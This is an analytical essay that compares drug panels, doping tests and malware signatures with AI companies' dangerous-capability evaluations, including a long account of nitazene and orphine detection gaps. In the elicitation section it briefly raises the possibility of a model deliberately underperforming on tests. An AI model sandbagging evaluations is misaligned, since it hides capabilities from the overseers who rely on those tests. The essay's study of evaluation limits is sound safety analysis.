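# Designer drugs, fixed screening panels and what they suggest about testing AI for dangerous capabilities

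## How fixed lists are used to test for drugs and for dangerous AI capabilities

A designer drug is a compound made by altering the molecule of a known drug, usually to get similar effects from something the law does not yet name. Drug agencies call a compound a new psychoactive substance if it appeared recently and was not itself under international control at the time. The United Nations drugs office was monitoring over 950 of these substances at the end of 2019, according to *How to perform spectrum-based LC-HR-MS screening for more than 1,000 NPS* (Davidsen, Mardal and colleagues, 2020). They cause problems for laboratories because most drug tests look for a fixed list of substances chosen in advance and can miss a drug that is not on it.

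Anti-doping laboratories and antivirus programs can also miss what is not on their lists, and AI developers now use lists too. Before releasing a powerful model, the largest AI companies test whether it could help someone cause harm in a few named ways, such as building a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. Drug testers have decades of experience with drugs that were not on their lists, and how much of it applies to AI depends on how similar the tests are.

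### Drug panels

A drug panel is a list of analytes (the substances a laboratory measures) and their cutoffs (the concentrations at which a result counts as positive). The US health department, HHS, sets the panel for testing federal employees, with cutoffs for an initial test and a confirmatory one. Fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, joined the federal panel on July 7, 2025, and PolicyRisk's *Mandatory Guidelines for Federal Workplace Drug Testing Programs* gives its urine cutoff as one nanogram per millilitre in both tests. A hospital's panel can be very short. *Patterns of Detecting Substances of Abuse in a Large Series of Patients* describes a four-item panel from a university hospital in Gran Canaria, covering amphetamines, cocaine, cannabinoids and opiates.

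The initial test is normally an immunoassay, a quick test in which antibodies bind to a target drug or its metabolite, the substance the body turns the drug into. In a common design, the reagent contains copies of the drug with a label attached. Drug molecules from the urine compete with these labelled copies for the antibodies, so the more drug the sample contains, the more label stays free. An instrument measures the free label. The test is cheap and automated, and a hospital can run it at any hour.

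Antibodies bind to a molecule's shape, so a test may also respond to molecules shaped like its target, which toxicologists call cross-reactivity. The opiate immunoassay in *Retrospective Metabolomics Profiling of Clinical Urine Drug Screen Samples* has a cutoff set for morphine. It responds to some related opioids at about the same concentration, but to others only at concentrations many times higher. Cross-reactivity may allow a test to detect an unlisted drug that resembles a listed one, but it may also make a harmless medicine test positive. *Residents' Knowledge regarding Recreational Drug Screening Immunoassays at a Swiss Hospital Group* describes false positives from cross-reactivity as common in tests for amphetamines and very unlikely in tests for the cocaine metabolite.

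Laboratories therefore follow a positive immunoassay with a confirmatory test, usually by mass spectrometry. A column first separates the molecules in the sample. The instrument then gives them an electric charge, measures their mass, breaks them up by colliding them with a gas, and measures the masses of the fragments. Analysts compare the fragment pattern with that of a reference standard, a pure sample of the drug.

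The fragments matter because different drugs can have exactly the same mass. Davidsen and colleagues tested 42 new psychoactive substances against a shared database of fragment masses from 28 laboratories. Mass alone left as many as 22 candidates for a single sample. With the fragments, the software ranked the correct drug first for 37 of the 42 in every version of the trial. For three others, a close chemical relative ranked higher in at least one version, and the remaining two ended in a tie. This is a good result for a database, but because it did not always single out the correct drug, Davidsen and colleagues call a reference standard essential for unambiguous identification. They also say that buying a standard for every new drug is too expensive, and that standards for the newest drugs are often unavailable. Confirmation is therefore also limited to a list, namely the drugs for which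 the laboratory has standards.

In federal workplace testing, a physician then reviews each laboratory positive and may verify it as negative, for example because a prescription explains it. The guidelines in the Federal Register (2023) require these physicians to report such reversals twice a year. Laboratories ordinarily run confirmation tests only on samples that screen positive, so these tests lower the false positive rate (the share of harmless cases that testing flags) but do not find drugs that the immunoassay missed.

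Some clinics skip the immunoassay for the drugs they care about most and use mass spectrometry instead. *Urine Drug Testing at an Ambulatory Pain Clinic in Patients Receiving Opioids* describes a clinic that screened every sample from patients with cancer pain for opioids this way and used immunoassays for the other drug classes. Mass spectrometry is far better than an immunoassay, but the opioid screen is still a targeted test, so it can report only the substances on its list.

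### Doping tests and malware scans

Doping control follows a similar routine with a longer list. The World Anti-Doping Agency publishes a Prohibited List every year. An athlete gives urine under supervision and divides it between two bottles, A and B, which are then sealed. An accredited laboratory screens the A sample, mostly by mass spectrometry, for prohibited substances and their metabolites. If it finds one, it repeats the analysis on a fresh portion of A and compares the result with a reference. An athlete who disputes the finding can have the B sample tested. Laboratories report some substances at any concentration and others only above a set limit. The Prohibited List also bans, in general wording, certain relatives of the drugs it names, but a laboratory can report a relative only if one of its methods detects it.

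A malware scanner recognises known malware by its signatures, which are patterns taken from earlier samples. Analysts at a security company get hold of a malicious file, work out what it does, and extract something distinctive from it. This may be a hash, which is a short string computed from the whole file, or a sequence of bytes from inside it. The company sends the signature to its customers' machines, where the scanner checks each new file against the database and blocks any match. A hash matches only identical copies, while a byte sequence also matches variants that contain the same code, much as an antibody binds to molecules similar to its target. Commercial products now combine signatures with other methods, but a scanner that uses only signatures can find only malware that an analyst has already examined or that closely resembles it.

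### Dangerous capability evaluations

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. Toby Shevlane and colleagues set out the approach in 2023, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cites them on the connection between what a model can do and the conditions in which people use it.

The work begins with a choice of categories. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) specifies four:

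- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- cyberattack
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour

Developers who sign the code must always assess these four and also look for others, according to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The same four make up the list in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties in Europe and California. It is a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does about the results.

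Other lists differ slightly. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an older, voluntary policy, tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The EU code counts automated AI research, in which models do the work of building better models, as one source of loss of control, while Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a separate threshold for it. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that a risk should be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable to be added to its list. Critics dispute what such conditions leave out. The requirement that a risk be measurable also applies in drug testing, where a laboratory cannot usefully add a substance to its panel until it has an assay for it.

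*Frontier Capability Assessments*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes the usual method for designing test tasks. Experts work out how a given harm might come about and what obstacles currently stand in the way, and testers then write tasks that represent those obstacles. The cheapest approach compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model already judged safe. A more direct approach tests for a particular bottleneck, for example by asking the model to troubleshoot virology experiments and comparing its answers with those of experts. The most realistic approach, and by far the most expensive, simulates a long stretch of the harmful activity with safe substitutes and measures how much better novices do with the model than without it.

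The result of a capability test can depend on the task chosen. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites two studies of AI help with biology. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. The other, a laboratory trial with 153 participants using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on whether people completed the multistage work at the bench. A developer who had run only one of these studies would have formed quite a different impression from one who had run only the other.

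Then the testers try to get the model to perform as well as it can, which they call elicitation. Commercial models refuse many dangerous requests, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. Testers therefore often use a version with weaker refusals, and they may give it tools, better prompts, more computing time or extra training on the subject. The Frontier Model Forum advises matching the effort to what a realistic attacker could manage. Testers also have to check whether a model with a low score was deliberately underperforming, which a urine sample can't do.

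Developers then compare the results with a threshold. OpenAI's middle tier for chemical and biological weapons, for example, covers models that give novices meaningful help in creating known threats, relative to the tools available in 2021. The Frontier Model Forum uses expert human performance as one reference point. If a novice with the model still does much worse than an expert on the key tasks, those tasks probably remain a bottleneck. But the Forum acknowledges that deciding which level of performance lowers a barrier is among the hardest parts of the exercise.

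Last, the developer decides on safeguards or release. OpenAI's procedure resembles the drug laboratory's two steps: it runs scalable tests first, then weighs slower evidence such as expert attempts to misuse the model. In August 2026 the company applied its Preparedness Framework to Astra, an unreleased model. The top cyber threshold, Critical, covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given a high-level goal. After several days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra met this threshold. It tightened security around the model and paused internal work with it that did not yet meet the stricter controls. OpenAI acted before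 it had a confirmed positive, which is more cautious than the rule in workplace drug testing.

### Two ways to miss a danger

The four tests use different equipment but have the same basic structure. Somebody decides in advance what to look for and builds a procedure that responds to it, and a response above some level leads to action. Any such test can miss a danger that is not on the list. It can also miss one that is on the list, for example because the drug's concentration fell below the cutoff or because the testers never got the model to show what it could do.

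Two quantities keep these failures apart. Coverage is the share of dangerous cases that belong to something on the list. Sensitivity is the share of listed dangerous cases that the test detects. If the test responds to nothing outside its list, then

**share detected = coverage × sensitivity**

This is elementary probability, not a finding from toxicology or AI research. For example, suppose 100 people have each taken a dangerous drug. Eighty of them took a drug on the panel, so coverage is 0.80, and the test detects 95% of people who took a listed drug, so sensitivity is 0.95. The test then detects 76 of the 100 people. Of the 24 it misses, 20 took an unlisted drug and 4 took a listed one.

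A perfect assay would detect only those 4 additional people. If the laboratory instead adds one drug to the panel, and 10 of the 20 people who took unlisted drugs had taken that one, coverage rises to 0.90 and, at the same sensitivity, the share detected rises to 85.5%. The test may also respond to some unlisted drugs through cross-reactivity. If it detects a share *c* of the unlisted cases, the total share detected is coverage × sensitivity + (1 − coverage) × *c*. With *c* at 0.10, the original panel would detect 2 more people, for a total of 78.

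Coverage is the share of cases a panel can detect, so a panel can omit hundreds of rare compounds and still have high coverage if nearly everyone takes the common ones. Coverage can also fall sharply without any change to the panel if users switch to drugs that aren't on it.

Coverage is also much harder to measure than sensitivity. A laboratory can estimate sensitivity by running samples whose contents it already knows. Unlisted drugs test negative, just as harmless samples do, so estimating coverage requires evidence from outside the test, such as drug seizures or hospital admissions. For AI, it is unclear what should count as a case. It could be a model with a dangerous capability or one of many ways a single model could do harm, and nobody has a complete count of either. The formula still helps separate cases missed because they aren't on the list from listed cases that the test fails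 to detect, but any number put into it for AI today would be a guess.

### What a negative result means

*Patterns of Detecting Substances of Abuse in a Large Series of Patients* defines a negative result on a drug panel as meaning that the listed substance was absent or was present below the cutoff. The pain clinic study adds that a clinician should consider when the patient last took the drug, how the patient's body breaks it down, and how sensitive the assay is. Any of these might cause a test to miss a listed drug. A negative result gives no information about a drug that is not on the panel and does not cross-react.

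A negative doping test means that the laboratory's methods found no reportable amount of a prohibited substance in the sample taken that day. A clean malware scan means that no file the scanner checked matched a signature in its database at the time. The same stored sample can test positive later, once the laboratory has a new method, and the same file can be flagged once the company has a new signature.

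A negative result for an AI model means that particular testers, using particular tools for a limited time, did not get the model over the threshold on the tasks they had chosen. OpenAI treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers leave room for better techniques or give their results an expiry date, since users often find new ways to get more out of a model within months of its release. Unlike a urine sample, which gains no new drugs after the test, a model may later pass a bottleneck that it failed at launch if it is given better tools.

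Sensitivity is also harder to measure for models than for drugs, because measuring it requires known positives. *Comparison of Immunoassay Results near Cutoff Values with LC-MS/MS*, a study of people on probation, had few or no confirmed positives for benzodiazepines, cocaine and synthetic cannabinoids, and sensitivity cannot be estimated without any. A drug laboratory can get around this by adding a known amount of the drug to clean urine. Evaluators who want to know whether their tests would catch a model that can design a new pathogen currently have no such model to try them on.

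*Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities to which more than 100 conference participants contributed, concluded that tests could not yet rule out a given harmful capability. That conclusion concerns capabilities that evaluators already know to look for. Passing the listed tests is even weaker evidence that an AI system lacks a capability no one has named, and it is evidence only to the extent that the unnamed capability tends to rise and fall with the ones on the list.

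## Why drug tests miss new opioids

Laboratories in Europe reported 50 new psychoactive substances for the first time in 2025, about one a week, according to the European Union's drugs agency, which now monitors 1,050 (EUDA, 2026). The worldwide total rose from over 950 at the end of 2019 to over 1,500 by August 2026, according to the United Nations drugs office (UNODC, 2026).

These running totals overstate what a laboratory faces at any one time. UNODC's *World Drug Report 2026* (2026) counts 755 new psychoactive substances on the world market in 2024, 118 of them for the first time. So roughly one in six was a drug that no panel could have listed the year before. But coverage depends on how many people take each drug, and many of the 118 may have had few users. Following one family of drugs closely helps show whether tests miss many dangerous cases.

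### Nitazenes

Nitazenes are synthetic opioids that a Swiss drug company first made in the 1950s while looking for a safer painkiller than morphine. They proved too dangerous to become medicines. *Detection of Nitazenes (2-Benzylbenzimidazoles)* (Scully, Castle and colleagues, 2026) gives potency estimates from about a fifth of fentanyl's to about 43 times fentanyl's. People who take nitazenes often don't know it, because dealers mix them into heroin and sell them in fake oxycodone or diazepam tablets. According to EUDA, ten European countries seized more than 50,000 nitazene tablets in 2024. Its figure for 2022 is 380.

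Two nitazenes have been under international control since the 1960s. The recent wave began with isotonitazene, which countries first reported to the UN's early warning system in 2019. By February 2026 they had reported 34 nitazenes, and laboratories in at least 37 countries had found nitazenes in seized drugs or toxicology cases, according to UNODC's *Increasing nitazene and orphine analogues (synthetic opioids) and the implications* (2026).

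The most common nitazene in Britain has kept changing. In *Is nitazene-related mortality underestimated?*, Chen, Aldabergenov and colleagues counted 285 deaths with a nitazene finding that had been reported to a national mortality programme by March 2025, including 23 deaths in 2021 and 131 in 2023. The most common nitazene was isotonitazene in 2021, *N*-pyrrolidino etonitazene in 2022 and *N*-desethyl isotonitazene in 2023. A laboratory that tested each year only for the previous year's most common nitazene would have missed the most common one in both 2022 and 2023. In *Temporal and geographical patterns of nitazene detections in drug samples and biospecimens*, Zhu, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2026) also found shifts in which nitazenes were common in the United States, while positive biological samples rose from 11 in 2019 to 113 in 2024.

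Turnover isn't always this fast. *Nitazene-related deaths in Norway 2021-2024* lists 34 deaths for 2023 and 2024, and 29 of them involved metonitazene. Adding that one drug to a Norwegian panel would have covered most of the known nitazene deaths in those two years.

All of these counts include a nitazene only if some laboratory could detect it, which limits what they can show about panel coverage. A drug on no laboratory's list would be missing from the death counts as well as from the panels.

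### What nitazene test strips detect

Much of the direct evidence on how tests handle unfamiliar nitazenes comes from test strips, which are immunoassays that a user dips into water containing a little of the drug. Harm reduction services hand them out so that people can check a drug before taking it. Like the laboratory immunoassay, the strips work by competition, so a line in the test area means negative and no line means positive, the reverse of a pregnancy test.

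The Canadian company BTNX began selling the first nitazene test strips in early 2024. It had calibrated them on isotonitazene and gave results for only five other nitazenes. De Vrieze, Stove and Vandeputte (2024), in *Nitazene test strips*, tested them on 33 pure nitazenes dissolved in water. Two people read each strip without knowing which sample it came from, and image software was used to check the results. The strips detected 24 of the 33 at concentrations of 9,000 nanograms per millilitre or less. The detection limit for isotonitazene, the lowest concentration at which every repeat was positive, was 2,000 nanograms per millilitre in one manufacturing lot and 3,000 in another.

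Marland, Nisbet and Nic Daéid (2025), in *Evaluation of nitazene immunoassay test strips for rapid in-situ detection of nitazene*, tested 36 nitazenes at concentrations of up to 100,000 nanograms per millilitre (ng/mL) and detected 28 of them, or 78%. The detection limit was between 250 and 5,000 ng/mL for 27 of these and 100,000 ng/mL for the other. Those 27 are 75% of the compounds tested, close to the 73% that De Vrieze and colleagues found. The two laboratories' results differed for individual compounds, however. One nitazene tested positive at 3,000 ng/mL in the earlier study but not at 100,000 ng/mL in the later one, perhaps because of differences in sample preparation or between batches of strips.

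Both percentages count compounds rather than measure how often the strips detect street drugs, so a nitazene involved in dozens of deaths counts the same as one that hardly anybody has taken. The strips do better if the compounds are weighted by use. In both studies they detected the three nitazenes involved in the most British deaths from 2021 to 2023, as well as metonitazene, the main one in Norway. For several years, then, cross-reactivity allowed a test designed around isotonitazene to detect the nitazenes behind most nitazene deaths.

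Nitazene test strips do not detect every nitazene. Marland and colleagues point out that two of the nitazenes their strips missed had already been found in Britain, one of them in a death. Ontario's Drug Checking Community, a service in Toronto, has since tried two brands on street samples whose contents a laboratory had confirmed. NUAA's *How Well Do Drug Test Strips Actually Perform?*, a summary by an Australian drug users' organisation, gives an accuracy of 72% for the BTNX strip and 33% for a competitor, with many false negatives, especially for one nitazene. A strip's accuracy in a city therefore depends heavily on which nitazenes are sold there.

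The strips can also give false positives. Marland and colleagues saw none when they tested the strips on 93 other drugs and cutting agents at 100,000 nanograms per millilitre. But harm reduction services were reporting false positives with street heroin, and the team traced them to caffeine, which dealers often add. Caffeine makes the test line fade at concentrations from about 300,000 nanograms per millilitre. Three heroin samples from Scottish prisons, all free of nitazenes and roughly a quarter caffeine, each produced a faint line.

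BTNX instructs users to read a faint line as negative, which was correct for the three prison samples. De Vrieze and colleagues recommend reading it as positive to be safe, but that would have produced false positives for all three. Using less powder reduces the caffeine problem but also dilutes any nitazene in the sample.

*Decoding the Unseen* (Al-Juhani, Alasmari and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the literature on nitazene strips and found only five studies, all of the same brand. Only two compared strips with mass spectrometry on the same samples. The larger of these tested 11 street samples, eight of which contained a nitazene. The strips detected all eight in a concentrated solution and seven in a weaker one. With so few samples, even eight out of eight is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 63%. The manufacturer sponsored that study, and the review rates four of the five studies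 as having a high risk of bias. The review also lists caffeine as a cause of false negatives, although a fading line pushes this kind of strip towards a positive. The Toronto tests, which the review does not include, are probably a better guide to street use.

### Why antibodies recognise some relatives and not others

The maker of a test strip picks one or two target drugs and an antibody that binds to them. The antibody touches only part of the molecule, so a related drug that differs from the target elsewhere may bind almost as well, but one that differs where the antibody touches it may bind weakly or not at all. According to UNODC's alert, nitazene strips have gaps because they usually target isotonitazene, protonitazene or both, and the nitazene family is too varied for that to guarantee a response to every member.

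The strip responds to how closely a molecule resembles isotonitazene, which is only a rough guide to how dangerous the drug is. The antibody's binding site differs from the opioid receptor in the brain, so a change that stops a nitazene from binding to the antibody may not make it less dangerous. De Vrieze and colleagues report that one nitazene their strips missed is about as potent as fentanyl in laboratory tests.

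Chemists also cannot reliably predict how a test strip will respond to a new nitazene. Marland and colleagues compared pairs of compounds that differed by the same chemical change, which raised the detection limit in one pair and lowered it in another. They advise against inferring a new nitazene's detection limit from its structure alone and recommend testing each one as it appears.

### Orphines

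Cross-reactivity does not extend to the orphines, opioids with a different basic structure from both fentanyl and the nitazenes. UNODC warns that neither fentanyl strips nor nitazene strips detect them. De Vrieze and colleagues tested nitazene strips on brorphine, the first orphine on the drug market, because it somewhat resembles the nitazenes. The strips did not respond to it even at 500 times the concentration at which the better lot detected isotonitazene.

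Countries first reported brorphine, an orphine opioid, to the UN in 2019, and it came under international control in 2022. UNODC's alert lists 11 orphines so far, nine of them from 2024 and 2025. Orphines spread after China banned nitazenes as a class in July 2025. By then, nitazene test strips had been on sale for about a year and a half.

The American forensic research centre CFSRE (2026) has found one orphine, cychlorphine, in blood from 25 fatal overdoses. It received most of the samples in late 2025 and early 2026. Cychlorphine is about ten times as potent as fentanyl in laboratory tests. In 11 of the 25 cases, it was the only opioid in the blood. A laboratory that tested those 11 samples only for older opioids would have found none, even though an opioid may well have caused the deaths.

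Many laboratories still cannot detect some new opioids. Colombo Plan's *Emerging Global Synthetic Opioid Threats* (2026), a health alert from an Asian intergovernmental organisation, warns that opioid and fentanyl immunoassays do not detect orphines and that very few forensic laboratories test for the family comprehensively. Dangerous concentrations in blood may also be so low that routine screening misses them. Toward the Heart, a harm reduction programme in British Columbia, tells its clients that a standard urine screen does not detect cychlorphine. According to Midwest HIDTA, part of a US drug enforcement programme, many states cannot yet test for it, so some of the deaths it causes may be recorded as "undetermined" or attributed to another drug. A forensic centre in Tennessee at first traced the drug back to November 2025, but further research linked it to earlier deaths.

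Making the existing strips more sensitive to nitazenes would not help detect orphines, which the strips do not cover. Detecting them requires a new test.

### The case for using the strips anyway

The strips do find many dangerous samples. De Vrieze and colleagues tried theirs on six powders from the Belgian drug market, and all six tested positive. This was an easy test because the powders were almost pure nitazene. But they also estimated that the strips could detect most nitazenes at less than 1% of a sample's weight, and they mention a powder sold as heroin that contained 11% nitazene. A Canadian review, *Drug-Checking Technologies to Detect Compositions of Unregulated Substance Samples*, drew on 18 accuracy studies of drug-checking methods in general and found that strips had relatively high sensitivity for the substances they target.

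How much a negative strip result lowers the risk depends on which opioid has contaminated the supply. Suppose that 10 of every 100 heroin samples in a town contain a nitazene, and that a strip detects 80% of these and never gives a false positive. It flags 8 samples. Of the 92 that test negative, 2 contain a nitazene, so a negative result lowers the risk from 10% to about 2%. If the contaminant is an orphine instead, the strip flags nothing, and the risk after a negative result is still 10%. These numbers are invented, but the contrast holds for any strip that detects nitazenes and not orphines. A person with a negative result can't tell which case applies to them.

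The two laboratory teams got nearly the same results but drew different conclusions. De Vrieze and colleagues think the strips could become an important way to prevent overdoses, provided users know a negative doesn't mean a drug is safe. Marland and colleagues urge caution and call for other strategies, because false negatives could make people feel safer than they are. They also cite research in which some people given fentanyl strips took less of a drug, made sure they weren't alone or threw the drug away. Much therefore depends on what people do after a negative result, which neither laboratory study measured. UNODC accepts that strips help services engage with people who use drugs, but asks for local advice on their use and clear warnings about their limits.

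### Laboratory panels

The strip studies are poor evidence about laboratory panels. A mass spectrometer can test for hundreds of specific drugs without relying on one antibody's cross-reactivity, and it can detect them at far lower concentrations. The forensic institute in Victoria, Australia, where Scully and most of the co-authors work, screens blood for 327 common medicines and illicit drugs. If the circumstances of a death suggest a newer drug, the institute can add a second screen for more than 550 new psychoactive substances.

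The institute has kept adding nitazenes to this second screen, which covered two in August 2020, 11 by January 2022 and more than 30 by September 2025. The additions came in bursts, with none between January 2022 and January 2024. The institute added *N*-desethyl isotonitazene, the most common nitazene in British deaths in 2023, only at the end of that gap. Its one known case of the drug dates from a few months later.

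A panel of this size can still miss drugs, as two cases show. The institute found one nitazene in late 2021 through a broader search against a shared library of drug data, and added it to the panel around the same time. It added another in September 2025, more than a year after the death of a person whose blood contained it, and the drug was detected in that blood only in a later research analysis. The same blood contained two other nitazenes that were already on the panel when the person died, so the gap probably did not hide the death.

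Which deaths get the specialised screen may matter more than which drugs it covers. Between 2021 and 2025 the institute ran at least a basic toxicology test on 21,486 deaths, and 1,892, about 9%, went on to the specialised screen. The institute found nitazenes in 23 deaths overall. Scully and colleagues consider their threshold for ordering the screen fairly low, but they accept that some nitazene deaths may have gone unidentified. Adding more drugs to the screen would not identify those deaths, because the institute did not run it on them.

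### Drugs that break down before the test

A laboratory can test for the right drug and still find nothing if the drug has broken down before the analysis. In a study led from King's College London and published in February 2026, Chen and colleagues examined whether this happens with nitazenes. They injected each of twelve anaesthetised rats with one of three nitazenes, then took blood at death and again after the bodies had been refrigerated for a week. They froze all the samples and, after thawing them, analysed half immediately and the other half after a month in a refrigerator. British toxicologists typically take about a month to analyse a blood sample, according to King's College London's *UK's growing synthetic opioid problem* (2026). On average, only 14% of the original drug remained in the blood that had gone through both delays.

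After an 86% loss, a laboratory misses a case only if the remaining drug falls below its detection limit, which is about 0.05 nanograms per millilitre for the institute in Victoria. Blood that started with 2 nanograms would still contain 0.28, and the institute would find it. Blood that started with 0.3 would contain 0.04, and the institute would probably report nothing. Concentrations as low as 0.3 do occur in fatal cases, and the lowest the institute has measured in a death is about 0.1.

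Chen and colleagues used records from Birmingham and Solihull to estimate how many nitazene deaths laboratories might be missing. They forecast the number of drug deaths with no detected nitazene in 2023 from the figures for 2019 to 2022. They predicted 107 deaths, but there were 142, or 33% more. King's College London calls undetected nitazenes a credible explanation for at least some of the excess, and says that nitazene deaths have probably been underestimated by up to a third. Britain's National Crime Agency linked 333 deaths to nitazenes in 2024. If laboratories missed a third of nitazene deaths, the true total would be about 500.

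The animal experiment is stronger evidence than the estimate of a third. The 33% is the excess in deaths without a nitazene finding, not the share of nitazene deaths that laboratories missed. Calculating that share requires knowing how many of the 35 extra deaths involved a nitazene and how many nitazene deaths the laboratories found. If all 35 involved one, the laboratories missed a third of nitazene deaths if they had found 70 others, or half if they had found only 35 others. Some of the extra deaths may also have been unrelated to nitazenes, or may have involved one that nobody tested for, which would be a failure of coverage. The estimate also comes from only one area in one year. An earlier conference abstract by Copeland, the study's corresponding author, gave similar figures, with 16% of the drug remaining and deaths underestimated by 30%, but it describes the same research and so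 adds no independent support.

Other findings on the stability of nitazenes conflict. Scully and colleagues cite a study in which eight of them remained stable in refrigerated blood for 60 days, and another in which metonitazene broke down in post-mortem blood without preservative. Copeland's abstract reports losses both before and after the blood was drawn. A study of blood in tubes would miss the earlier losses, which may partly explain the conflict. The institute in Victoria draws blood as soon as possible after a body arrives and adds a preservative, which may prevent some of the loss, but Scully and colleagues still think they may have missed cases because of it.

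This kind of breakdown reduces a test's sensitivity, and adding more drugs to the list would not fix that. The three nitazenes in the rat experiment were all known drugs with working tests. Suppose a panel lists the nitazenes involved in 90% of nitazene deaths, but the laboratory detects only two-thirds of those deaths because of breakdown. It then detects 60% of all nitazene deaths. Completing the list would raise this to 67%. With the original list, handling the blood well enough to detect 95% of the listed cases would raise it to about 86%.

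Adding nitazenes' breakdown products to the screen might help, however. Copeland argues that if researchers can identify these products, laboratories will be able to recognise a nitazene death after the drug itself has gone. When Scully and colleagues did their analyses, their screen included only one such product, that of isotonitazene.

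## How tests for known items failed in doping control and malware detection

New opioids could be unusually hard to test for, because their makers replace them quickly and much of the testing relies on cheap immunoassays. Doping laboratories look for far more substances than hospitals do and mostly use mass spectrometry, while antivirus companies can update every customer's scanner over the internet. If tests missed unlisted items only because they were cheap or slow to update, these two fields should have much less trouble.

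### A steroid that no laboratory was looking for

In early June 2003, a newspaper reporter told an employee of the US Anti-Doping Agency (USADA) about a source who knew of an undetectable steroid in track and field. The source, a coach who did not give a name, phoned on June 5 and said that Victor Conte of the Bay Area Laboratory Co-Operative (BALCO) was supplying the drug to athletes. The coach then sent USADA a used syringe containing some of the drug. Outside magazine later identified the coach as Trevor Graham, who had trained the sprinter Marion Jones.

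The fullest account of what followed is in the American Arbitration Association's *United States Anti-Doping Agency v. John McEwen* (2004), a ruling on an American hammer thrower. USADA sent part of the liquid to the Olympic laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), which Don Catlin directed. The laboratory soon established that the liquid contained a relative of known anabolic steroids, but its standard test could not identify the compound. That test used gas chromatography, for which analysts treat a sample chemically and heat it into a gas. The compound broke down in the process. Adding the compound's name to a list would therefore not have been enough to detect it, and the laboratory needed a different method.

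By early July Catlin's team had worked out the structure and named the drug tetrahydrogestrinone, or THG. It resembled two banned steroids, gestrinone and trenbolone, and tests on cultured tissue showed that it was powerful. UCLA and an Australian laboratory each made a reference standard, and the University of Minnesota checked the structure independently. UCLA then developed a screening test that separates molecules in a liquid instead of a gas, which keeps THG intact. It also developed a confirmatory test, but could run it on only about five samples a day.

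Meanwhile, John McEwen had come second in the hammer throw at the US championships in Palo Alto, California, and given a urine sample on June 20. The next day the laboratory screened it for all the prohibited substances then known and found none. It would normally have reported the sample as negative, but USADA had told it to hold every sample from the championships until it could test for the new drug. On September 16 McEwen's sample tested positive for THG. This is unusually clear evidence of a gap in coverage, because the laboratory got opposite results from the same urine once it knew what to look for.

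UCLA had reported five athletes positive for THG by September 23, according to USADA's timeline. The laboratories accredited for Olympic testing received the method in late October, nearly five months after the coach's call. *Head of UCLA lab discovers previously untraceable steroid* (2003), in UCLA's student newspaper, the Daily Bruin, describes the positive samples as coming from athletes already cleared to compete. According to the arbitration ruling, which is more precise, the championship samples had passed the usual screen, but the laboratory had not yet reported them as negative.

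McEwen's lawyer used that distinction to argue that the laboratory had to report a sample as negative once it had passed every available test. The arbitrators disagreed. The rules already banned steroids of this kind without naming each one, and in their view an athlete has no right to know which tests a laboratory will run. McEwen received a two-year suspension.

The coach's tip also led to cases that did not depend on a positive test. Federal investigators pursued BALCO, and prosecutors announced indictments in February 2004. That October the runner Alvin Harrison received a four-year suspension for using several drugs that tests could not detect at the time, including the steroid athletes called "the clear". USADA lists this as a "non-analytical" case, meaning it rested on evidence other than a laboratory finding.

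Routine testing had not discovered THG, and USADA acknowledged at the time that normal laboratory tests would not have detected it. But laboratories sometimes find an unlisted steroid on their own. According to *In Vitro Androgen Bioassays as a Detection Method for Designer Androgens*, Catlin and colleagues discovered norbolethone in an athlete's urine in 2002. No company had ever sold it, but researchers had recorded its chemical signature during clinical trials in the 1960s. Catlin's team could match the sample to that record, but no such record existed for THG. According to the same review, chemists could make an almost limitless number of steroids not on the World Anti-Doping Agency's detection list.

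THG was probably not in wide use among the athletes tested, since the laboratory had potentially hundreds of samples to screen and reported only five athletes positive that September. Nobody knows how many other unlisted drugs athletes were taking that no coach reported.

Laboratories may also miss steroids that they do look for. *Investigations Into the Human Metabolism of Trestolone (7α‐Methyl‐19‐Nortestosterone)* (Piper, Fusshöller and Thevis, 2025) re-examines a steroid known since the 1960s and readily sold online. Laboratories knew of three breakdown products to look for in urine, yet none had reported a positive sample in two decades. Piper and colleagues suggest that the drug and its breakdown products may be difficult to measure with the usual equipment. If so, the tests were not sensitive enough, but it is also possible that few athletes took the drug.

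### Positive tests and anonymous surveys

In 2024, 0.78% of doping samples worldwide produced an adverse finding, meaning that a laboratory found a prohibited substance or signs of one. The French anti-doping agency (AFLD)'s *Activity Report 2025* (2026) gives this figure, which comes from the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA). France's rate in 2025 was 0.82%. India's rate in 2024 was 3.7%, or 260 positives from 7,113 samples, according to Dawn's *WADA names India worst doping offender for third straight year* (2025).

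These figures are shares of samples, not of athletes, and an agency may test the same athlete several times a year. Some adverse findings also involve athletes with medical permission to take the drug. More importantly, a low rate could mean either that few athletes dope or that testing misses most of those who do, and only evidence from outside the tests can show which is true.

In 2011 a research group assembled by WADA tried to get such evidence by asking athletes directly. The group surveyed 2,167 athletes at the World Championships in Athletics in Daegu, South Korea, and the Pan-Arab Games in Doha, Qatar. About 93% of those they approached agreed to take part. Ulrich, Pope and colleagues published the main results in 2018 in *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys*.

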